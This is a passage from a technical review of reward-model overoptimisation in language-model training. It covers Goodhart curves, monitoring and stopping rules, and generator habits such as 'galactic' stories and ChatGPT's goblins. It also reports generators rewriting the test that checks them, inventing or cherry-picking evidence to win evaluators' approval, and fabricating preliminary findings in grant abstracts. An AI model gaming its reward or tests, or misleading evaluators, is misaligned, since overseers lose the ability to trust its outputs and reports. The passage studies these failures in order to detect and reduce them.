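| True reward, compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The compressed reward improved the generator much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. After one pass through the prompts, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on public answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect. High variance alone isn't enough. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate, and training against it produced the largest rise in its own score without a matching rise in true quality.

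How much harm a ranking error does also depends on the generator. Shang and colleagues show that an error usually does little harm if the overrated answer still scores below the generator's average, because training will make that answer less likely anyway. An error can even help when the best answer is rare and a mediocre one is common. In that case, an accurate reward can first make the generator concentrate on the mediocre answer and stall there, and wrongly giving that answer a very low score avoids the delay. A version of accuracy that ignores the harmless errors usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, though still weakly.

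### Monitoring a training run

A reward that passes all these tests can still be unsafe to maximise, because training will produce texts that the tests didn't include. The reward normally rises during training whether or not the texts improve, so it can't be used to detect this problem. In alternating training, refitting the reward also changes what a given score means from one step to the next.

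The most important safeguard is an independent judge, preferably from a different model family and trained on different data. It should compare the generator's texts with those of a fixed earlier version, judging each pair in both orders. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) adds two checks that need no new texts. One includes relative length in the Bradley–Terry fit, so that a model gets less credit for wins that length can explain. The other has a second judge score the same answers.

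An external benchmark that is not used in training can also help test a learned reward. Baldo and colleagues used one benchmark for mental health conversations and another for creative writing. They treated a rising reward with a falling benchmark score as the sign of gaming. When a program can check some of the answers, keeping that program out of training gives an even clearer test, as in the RAL experiments.

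Length and diversity are easy to track at every step. A sudden change in average length is a reason to inspect the outputs, though it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Developers have to measure diversity across prompts, for example by counting common opening words and repeated phrases, because a stock phrase may look harmless in any one reply. They should keep the sampling temperature fixed, because changing it also changes diversity.

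If the learned reward is a discriminator, the developer can also compare the scores it gives to reference and generated texts. In one of Wiliński and colleagues' runs with a frozen reward, the AUC fell to 0.076, so the generator's answers almost always scored higher than the references.

People should still read samples regularly. The most informative samples are the highest-scoring texts, those on which the reward and the judge disagree, and a few chosen at random. Someone reading samples for a few minutes would have caught the flipped reward sign in the 2019 GPT-2 experiment.

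### When to stop

Stopping training at the right time can make a large difference. Raychev and colleagues trained a generator with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and its Elo rating peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment without added penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37.

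A workable rule for training against a frozen reward is:

1. Set aside at least 400 prompts that neither the reward model nor the generator trains on.
2. Every 10 to 25 steps, save the generator and have the independent judge compare its answers with the starting model's.
3. Stop if the win rate is below its best value by more than the margin of error three times in a row. Pause for human reading if length or diversity leaves a range set in advance.
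4. Return to the best saved version and test it on new prompts, preferably with human judges.

With 400 decided comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 5 points, so a fall of 2 points is no reason to stop. The last step corrects for luck, because if 20 saved versions are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the one with the highest measured win rate will appear nearly 5 points better than average.

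The stopping rule fails if the judge shares the reward's biases, because both scores will then rise while the texts get worse. It also works less well with alternating training, where scores can fall and recover as the discriminator learns to detect each new trick, so the developer has to wait longer before stopping. Stopping early also can't make up for a poor reward. When Raychev and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately and had not been trained to judge stories, the generator's best rating was 476, compared with 961 when they used the trained version of the same judge.

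## How generators game a learned reward, and whether refitting it helps

When a generator is trained on a learned reward, its score and the quality of its text often rise together at first, but then quality falls while the score keeps rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer can stop training before quality falls, but then loses any gains that further training could have brought. Another option is alternating training, which refits the reward to the generator's latest outputs between rounds of generator training.

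### How true quality rises and falls

Tracing this pattern with human judges would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They fitted much smaller reward models to 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised against the small models and used the large model's score as the true reward.

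For best-of-N selection, the true reward followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the gains turn into losses. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N−1)/N, so each value of d corresponds to a number of samples. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration.

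| d | Samples per prompt (N) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3.16 | about 60,000 | 1.16 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 0 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The return to zero at d = 5 is an extrapolation far beyond that range.

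Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R = d(α − β·log d), with its own constants. It moved much further from the original generator than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

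Simple random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing high scores then selects partly for noise, and the expected gain in quality is

gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. With this kind of random error alone, quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their experiments mainly to texts unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled texts, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length long after it has stopped helping.

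Methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in these methods, and correcting for length did not eliminate it.

More comparisons raise the peak, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

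σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random draws from a normal distribution is only about σ·√(2·log 2M) above average. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by just 40%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, since ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

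Aouad and colleagues tested this over the same range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model judging instead of people. The predicted curve fitted the peak reward closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a generator, so the advice about KL divergence remains untested for reinforcement learning.

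### "Okay" and "galactic"

These curves don't show what a generator does to raise its average score. Baldo and colleagues looked for this in their counselling and story experiments. In each, they trained a 35-billion-parameter generator for 200 steps against a frozen reward model. The learned scores rose throughout, but scores on the external benchmarks fell, from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories.

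The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model for stories was trained on Reddit votes, so the stories may exaggerate a theme that those readers enjoyed.

Neither habit would matter much in a single text. A counsellor can reasonably start a reply with "Okay", and a story can be set in space. But the reward model scores each text separately, so the generator loses no reward by repeating itself across texts. Of the counselling benchmark's ratings, the one for natural, unrepetitive language fell furthest, from 3.29 at the generator's best point to 2.52 at the end.

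The generator also picked up habits in the reasoning it wrote before its stories, although the reward model never scored that reasoning. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. One explanation is that reinforcement learning raises the probability of all the reasoning before a high-scoring story, whether or not it contributed to the score.

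### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties as bad habits appear. It works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits in the outputs that training is reinforcing.
2. If it finds a new habit in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a description of the habit, which becomes a penalty.
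3. A smaller model checks every new output against the current list of penalties.
4. The training program drops a penalty once none of the sampled outputs trigger it.

The reward for a text is the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty the text triggers. For example, a reply that scores 1.6 but triggers two penalties gets 0.6, so a plainer reply that scores 0.9 and triggers none does better.

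| | Counselling, peak | Counselling, end | Stories, peak | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peaks and made the later falls smaller, but they didn't eliminate the falls, and the most common habits survived at low rates. Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in several outputs, and only if the large model identifies it as bad. In counselling, "Okay" openings spread just as they had without penalties until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered them.

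Baldo and colleagues tried to make the penalties unnecessary by teaching the reward model about the habits. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the counselling outputs, in which a reply that triggered no penalty was labelled better than one that did. They added these to the original set of about 30,000 examples, retrained the reward model and started again. The benchmark score rose and then fell as before, and the generator exploited mostly different habits.

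This result is evidence against retraining once on a list of known faults, but weaker evidence against refitting in general. No person judged the new pairs. The preferred replies also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new data may have reinforced any faults nobody had found. The retrained model's accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and the model was not updated during the second run.

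Baldo and colleagues also trained on whole conversations, in which the reward model could see the generator's earlier replies. This meant it could in principle penalise a reply for repeating an opening. The benchmark score still declined.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI released models with a similar habit. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced much of it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select.

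ChatGPT's Nerdy style produced only 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times as high as in its other responses. OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs that mentioned these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

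OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had been told to be nerdy, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that instruction. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI reused model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Each round of reuse would make the next model more likely to repeat the habit, even without the original reward. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

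OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding tool.

OpenAI doesn't say how it built the Nerdy reward, which could have come from human comparisons, a written rubric or a model acting as judge. We therefore can't tell from this episode which of these is easier to game. But the episode does show that correcting a reward may come too late if its effects are already in the training data.

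### Freezing or refitting the same reward

A discriminator that keeps training should be harder to exploit in this way. If "galactic" appears in almost every generated story but few human ones, the word identifies a story as generated, and the next refit will lower the reward for using it. PARED, which scores answers on eight named features, provides the clearest test because Wiliński and colleagues ran it with both a frozen and a refitted discriminator, keeping the features and starting model the same.

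Length was one of the eight features, and the discriminator gave it a positive weight in the initial fit, so longer answers were scored as more likely to be references. For adult users, the weights on length and its square were 2.57 and 2.75, with length measured in units of 2,048 tokens. If nothing else about an answer changed and interactions between features had no effect, lengthening it from 574 to 1,480 tokens would multiply the discriminator's estimated odds that it was a reference by about 10.

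Under the frozen reward, the fine-tuned generator made this change. Its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the references averaged 532. With refitting, the average stayed near 648. A separate model compared each trained generator's answers with those of the original model. The table gives the win rates, excluding ties, and also covers a version of the experiment without the length feature.

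| Starting model and features | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original, with length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

The first row is strong evidence that refitting can stop a generator from exploiting a known weakness. The other rows show that refitting isn't always necessary. Removing length from the reward worked almost as well for the fine-tuned generator, and it helped the original one far more than refitting did. But a developer has to know which feature to remove. This is fairly easy when the reward has eight named features, but an ordinary neural reward model has no such list.

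### Oysters and microplastics

Bou and colleagues found a more extreme failure with a frozen judge in an experiment on research abstracts. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw a generated abstract beside a real one and had to pick the real one. The generator got a reward of 1 if the judge picked its abstract and 0 otherwise. The researchers even told the judge that the real abstracts were biomedical.

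The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, though their wording differed. Because every prompt was the same, a theme that once got an undeserved high score from the judge could be used every time. RAL's retrained discriminator, by contrast, had kept the abstracts biomedical and varied.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refitting, because the two judges differed in other ways. RAL's discriminator was a different model, had trained on the reference abstracts, judged one abstract at a time and gave a probability instead of a verdict. A fairer test would be to compare RAL with a version whose discriminator was trained for a while and then frozen.

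### A test that the generator could edit

Verifiers can have loopholes too, and a discriminator may help close them. Damani and colleagues used a version of the Countdown number puzzles in which the generator returned two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checked it. They instructed the generator not to change the test, but the verifier ran whatever test came back, so the generator could pass by rewriting it. They measured true accuracy with an untouched copy of the test.

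When trained by reinforcement learning with this verifier alone, the generator soon stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the test instead. VARL, which multiplies the verifier's score by the discriminator's, raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the accuracy reached with a verifier that did not reward rewriting the test. With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back to almost zero.

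About 10% of the references also cheated. Suppose the discriminator could see only whether an answer cheats, and 90% of the generator's passing answers do. The best discriminator would then give a cheating answer a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one 0.9. Both pass the verifier, so the honest answer gets nine times the reward. By this reasoning, the pressure against cheating should disappear once the generator's cheating rate falls to 10%, the same as in the references. The measured rate was only 1%, so the real discriminator must have relied on more than whether an answer cheats.

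The generator performed much worse when Damani and colleagues added the two scores instead of multiplying them. With addition, a cheating answer still earned 1 from the verifier even if the discriminator gave it 0.

This experiment shows that adding a discriminator helps but, like the oyster comparison, it doesn't isolate the effect of refitting. The starting model also made cheating unusually likely, because it had been fine-tuned on the references, some of which contained cheating. Bou and colleagues saw little cheating on the same task with generators that had not been trained on such examples. Damani and colleagues warn that VARL will not always prevent gaming.

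### A frozen reward that stayed stable

Refitting may be unnecessary if a frozen reward is accurate enough and leaves little to gain from extreme scores. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with a critic, the extra network that PPO trains to predict the final reward. They trained one on about 560,000 maths solutions labelled by a verifier, froze it and used its prediction as the only reward for a 4-billion-parameter generator. The critic distinguished right solutions from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.96 on recent outputs.

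Even so, the critic's raw score was easy to exploit. Among solutions to the same problem that were equally right or wrong, the critic scored longer ones lower. The generator responded by shortening its reasoning by 73% within 100 steps.

Li and colleagues estimated how the score varied with length among solutions with the same outcome, and subtracted that effect. They then converted the corrected score into a binary reward, 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. This reward agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of a calibration sample. With a threshold of 0.52, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 get the same reward, so training doesn't push the generator to raise the score of a solution that already passes.

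Three runs with the binary reward stayed stable for 310 to 378 steps, without refitting or a KL penalty. With the length correction but no threshold, the generator did better for a while, reaching 29.2% on a set of competition problems, compared with a peak of 25.0% when training with the verifier. It later lost the gain, and its answers drifted in length. The binary reward therefore kept training stable but prevented some possible improvement.

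This is good evidence that a frozen reward doesn't have to fail, but the conditions were favourable. Maths problems have clear right answers, and the critic had been trained on far more labels than most developers can get. The generator also had little room to drift, since its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose only from 40.0% to 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for training with the verifier.

A binary reward does not prevent gaming by itself. The judge in the oyster experiment gave only 1 or 0, and the generator still gamed it. A threshold removes the incentive to make a passing text more extreme, but a bad text that passes still gets the full reward, so training will make such texts more common.

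### Why refitting can go in circles

Refitting can make the generator overshoot first in one direction and then in the other. Suppose the references average 500 tokens, the generator's answers average 300, and the discriminator has only a single weight on length. It will give longer answers a higher reward, with no upper limit. If the generator trains for long enough before the next refit, its answers may reach 700 tokens. The refitted discriminator will then reward shorter answers, and the generator may end up well below 500. PARED's frozen run resembles the first half of this cycle, with no refit to correct it.

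More frequent refits and smaller generator updates reduce the overshoot. A discriminator that can recognise a middle value, for example by using the square of the length, also helps. But VARL's stories still swung in length this way when the discriminator read them in full.

With larger models, the cycles involve more than length, as in RAL's experiments on abstracts. A cycle can still improve the generator if each round removes a real difference between its text and the references. Rounds are wasted when the generator returns to tricks that the discriminator no longer detects. RARO and RAL use replay buffers to try to prevent this.

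### KL penalties and ensembles

The easiest protection to add is a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Training settled sooner, but the true reward at any given distance from the original generator did not improve. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

On the editable-test puzzles, Damani and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning with no KL penalty and with two penalty strengths. The generator cheated more than 96% of the time in every case, probably because even the stronger penalty was small compared with the reward. Suppose the starting model cheats in 10% of its answers. A generator that always cheats, but otherwise writes as before, has a KL divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.3 from the starting model. At the strongest setting tested, β = 0.01,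 the penalty is therefore 0.023, while the reward for passing the test is 1.

A much larger β wouldn't solve the problem, because the KL penalty depends only on how far the generator has moved, not on whether the change is good. A generator that always solved the puzzle honestly would have a divergence of log 5 ≈ 1.6, so a penalty heavy enough to prevent cheating would also prevent most of the improvement.

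Another approach is to train an ensemble, several reward models with different random starting points or training data, and to trust a text's scores less when they differ between models. Suppose three reward models give an honest reply scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, and a padded reply 2.5, 0.4 and 0.7. The padded reply has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0. If the developer uses each reply's lowest score, the honest reply ranks higher, with 0.9 against 0.4. A less cautious method is to subtract a multiple of the scores' spread from their average.

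This protects against errors that the reward models don't share. But if all three learned from labellers who preferred long answers, all three may overrate padding, and then even the lowest score will be too high. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites a study that found they reduce reward gaming without eliminating it. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for scoring, though a developer with only a fixed set of comparisons may have few better options.

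### New labels and audits

Fresh human comparisons can correct errors that the whole ensemble shares. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward becomes

R = d(α − β·log d + β·log k).

The gain over a single round is β·d·log k. With β = 0.2 and d = 10, four rounds would add about 2.8 to the true reward, and going to eight would add another 1.4. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, continuous labelling improved summaries but not fiction.

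Moya and colleagues give a more basic argument for collecting new information. They consider a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The training record, which contains the prompts, the answers and the verifier's verdicts, would be identical if the accepted wrong answers were right, so no analysis of the record alone can show that the verifier makes mistakes. For the same reason, no penalty computed from the generator and the verifier can be guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also reducing right ones.

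The argument applies equally to a frozen reward model that accepts or rejects texts. It also helps explain why some remedies work better than others. VARL adds reference answers and Dynalize adds a second model's assessment of which habits are bad, while a KL penalty adds no information beyond the starting model.

Moya and colleagues propose an audit that checks whether some of the accepted answers are correct. The training program then adjusts each update to make the wrong answers found by the audit less likely, without slowing the rise in the overall acceptance rate. They tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest.

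| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 2.2% |
| Auditing a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| Auditing every accepted answer | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, so its score did not reveal the failure. Auditing early also matters, because errors that are already common receive more of each update. In a simpler simulation, correctness improved when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

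The digit task had known answers, so the audits were easy and exact. An auditor of stories or advice would have to judge quality, which even trained labellers often disagree about.

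## What labels and examples leave undetermined

Audits and fresh labels can correct a reward model that misjudges some texts, but not one whose labels measure the wrong thing. In reward gaming, the generator exploits the reward model's prediction errors to produce texts that score well but that the labellers would have rejected. When the reward is misspecified, the reward model may predict the labels or recognise the reference texts perfectly, but maximising its score still doesn't give the developer what they wanted.

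Showing high-scoring texts to the original labellers often reveals which problem a developer has. If the labellers reject the texts, their new labels can correct the reward. If they approve of texts that the developer considers bad, more labels of the same kind will only reinforce the fault. The summariser that learned to copy sentences in 2019 had a misspecified reward of this kind, because its labellers preferred the copies.

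Some cases are mixed, such as the "galactic" stories from Baldo and colleagues' generator. Their fault appears only across many stories, so labels on one story at a time would never record it.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

Even with unlimited data, several reward functions can fit the data equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards are consistent with each kind of data. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result when used.

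The Bradley–Terry model leaves a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt, which is harmless in this sense. Reward shaping is also harmless if training doesn't discount later rewards. If writers choose texts as maximum entropy IRL assumes, shaping is the only ambiguity left in a reward function for text.

If the examples are always the best possible texts, they leave much more of the reward undetermined. Any reward that scores those texts highest fits, whatever scores it gives to the rest. An archive with one perfect answer per question doesn't show whether a mediocre answer is better than gibberish. The scores of imperfect answers matter when a KL penalty spreads the generator's probability over many answers, though they wouldn't if it always wrote the perfect one.

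Comparisons reveal the size of a preference only because people are inconsistent. If labellers always chose the better reply, their choices would show the order of the replies but not the gaps between them. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 would fit as well as 0, 1 and 10. In the earlier KL-penalty example with three replies and β = 1, the optimal policy produces the best reply with probability 0.53 under the first set of scores and more than 0.99 under the second.

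Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity about the reward function if each source rules out some reward functions that the other does not. However, they find that most sources from the same environment leave similar ambiguities.

### Two rewards that disagree on new text

Limited data can leave a more harmful ambiguity. Suppose that in every labelled comparison of medical answers, the better answer is correct and cites a source, while the worse one is wrong and cites nothing. A reward for correctness and a reward for citing sources then fit the labels equally well. The table shows the results of training a generator on each reward with β = 0.5.

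| Answer | Share before training | Reward for correctness | Reward for citing | Share after training on correctness | Share after training on citing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, cites a source | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Correct, no source | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, cites a source | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Wrong, no source | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 83% under the reward for correctness and falls to 36% under the reward for citing. Both rewards would predict similar test comparisons perfectly. A few comparisons between correct answers without sources and wrong answers with them would distinguish the two. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) call the error of rewarding the wrong property causal misidentification. They recommend collecting data through targeted interventions, because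 ordinary preference data may never separate the two properties.

When the labels don't settle a question, the reward model's answer may come from the language model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models based on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. One developer had trained a Gemma reward model and a Llama reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom".

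The pattern was similar across ten leading reward models. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma models concerned relationships and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. For the Llama models, an average of 3.67 concerned relationships and 2.33 concerned individual achievement or freedom. The same difference appeared in the original language models, and it persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data. Malik and colleagues found a related effect in full replies, which are a less artificial test than one-word answers. Reward models gave slightly higher scores to text from their own base model's family, whatever preference data they were trained on.

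### Wrong assumptions about people

The assumption that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes about how people choose can be wrong. Suppose a journal limits abstracts to 250 words. A method that assumes writers could have chosen any length will infer that readers dislike longer abstracts, and training on more abstracts from the journal won't correct the error.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of such errors. A generator that only has to imitate the archive can still learn from a reward that misrepresents the writers' motives. But the error matters if the developer wants to know what the writers valued, for example to train a generator that writes better than they did.

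*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that a tiny error in the assumed behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. It measures the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the assumed discount on later rewards is even slightly wrong, the distance can reach 0.5, where the rewards are almost unrelated.

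Reward shaping can change a text's total reward when later tokens are discounted. For example, a reward function might add 1,000 points when the generator writes "therefore" and subtract them at the final token. Without discounting, the word doesn't change the total. If each token counts 1% less than the one before, a deduction 100 tokens later removes only 366 points, so writing "therefore" gains 634. Scoring each text as a whole avoids this problem.

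Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. A writer who uses one of two phrases 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like one who uses it 49.9% of the time, but their preferences are opposite. Such a weak preference would barely affect a generator trained with a KL penalty of ordinary strength, but a generator trained without any penalty would learn to use one phrase every time.

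These theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which errors in the inferred reward shrank as the model of behaviour became more accurate. Misjudging how reliably people choose the better option is less serious, because it only rescales the reward, which the developer can offset by adjusting the KL penalty. Errors about how actions change the environment can't arise within a single text, but they can in a conversation, where the next state includes the user's reply.

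### What judges approve and what is true

People often have to judge answers they have no time to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on such judgements makes a generator more correct or only more convincing, measuring correctness separately from the approval of evaluators with limited time.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the passage. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so the training reward checked whether a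 program passed the two easiest tests.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they approved | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The trained models learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the passage, and to write less readable programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

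These results are weaker evidence than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. The generator was given only the opening, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Neither model could usually identify the right answer, so training could improve little except the argument.

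Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer generator and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore made a large difference, but it wasn't the only reason the original result disappeared. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain models in the other two settings.

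*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates human judges who lack time to read long documents, and that many companies also have to shorten texts during training. The first point is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the generator. The evaluators' errors were real, so the experiment still shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens when the generator has the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and say that training on user feedback has already caused this problem in deployed systems.

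### What passes for a reference text

A discriminator has a similar limitation, because it rewards a text for seeming to come from the reference set. This works well for multiplication, where the question determines the answer and every reference answer is correct, but less well when the writers of the reference texts knew something that isn't in the prompt.

Bou and colleagues' grant-abstract generator received only a title, but many real abstracts describe experiments the applicants have already done. For a proposal on treating acute kidney injury with antioxidant nanoparticles, the generator wrote that the nanoparticles had outperformed bardoxolone methyl, a drug in clinical development, in preliminary studies in mice. The real applicant had tested particles made from tellurium and caffeic acid. For a proposal on ageing bone marrow, the generator reported finding that a protein called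 Zfp335 was essential to young blood stem cells and defective in old ones. The real applicant proposed to search for such proteins and reported no such discovery. Both generated abstracts fooled all five model judges and most human evaluators.

Even a perfect discriminator would reward these inventions. Suppose 80% of real abstracts cite preliminary findings and none of the generated ones do. A perfect discriminator that used only this feature would score an abstract without findings 0.2/(0.2 + 1) = 0.17, and the first abstract with an invented finding close to 1. The reward would stop favouring invented findings only when 80% of the generated abstracts contained them, and refitting the discriminator would keep the generator at that level. Supervised fine-tuning on the same titles and abstracts would also train the generator to invent findings, because the real abstracts contain findings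 that can't be inferred from their titles.

### One reward for people who disagree

A single reward fitted to many people's choices works like a voting system. Suppose three people rank answer A first, B second and C last, and two people rank B first, C second and A last. If every pair is compared equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.3 for B, 0 for A and −1.2 for C. The reward therefore favours B, although three of the five people rank A first.

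*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) cites a proof that a regularised Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer. Suppose three voters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2, so B ranks first. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two. The reward's ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other answers the developer includes.

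The data can't show whether A or B is the better choice. A is the majority's favourite but the minority's last choice, while B is a compromise that nobody ranks last. The developer has to decide whether giving the majority its favourite matters more than avoiding anyone's last choice. A developer who uses the standard loss makes that decision without anyone discussing it.

A simple reward can contradict a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers 200-word answers to both shorter and longer ones, a reward that is linear in length can't give 200 words the highest score. Nasipuri and colleagues developed a fitting method that penalises contradictions of majority and unanimous choices. On a dataset with separate labels for each annotator, it produced 16.12% fewer contradictions than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit. Modern reward models learn their own features, so they are less restricted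 in this way.

Averaging also hides whose preferences the reward represents. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that reward models scored words for identity groups much lower than people did in independent ratings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that users' characteristics can distort the data. For example, if experts ask most of the technical questions and prefer brief answers, the reward model may learn that technical answers should be brief. A beginner who asks a technical question will then get an answer written for experts.

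### Supplying the missing information

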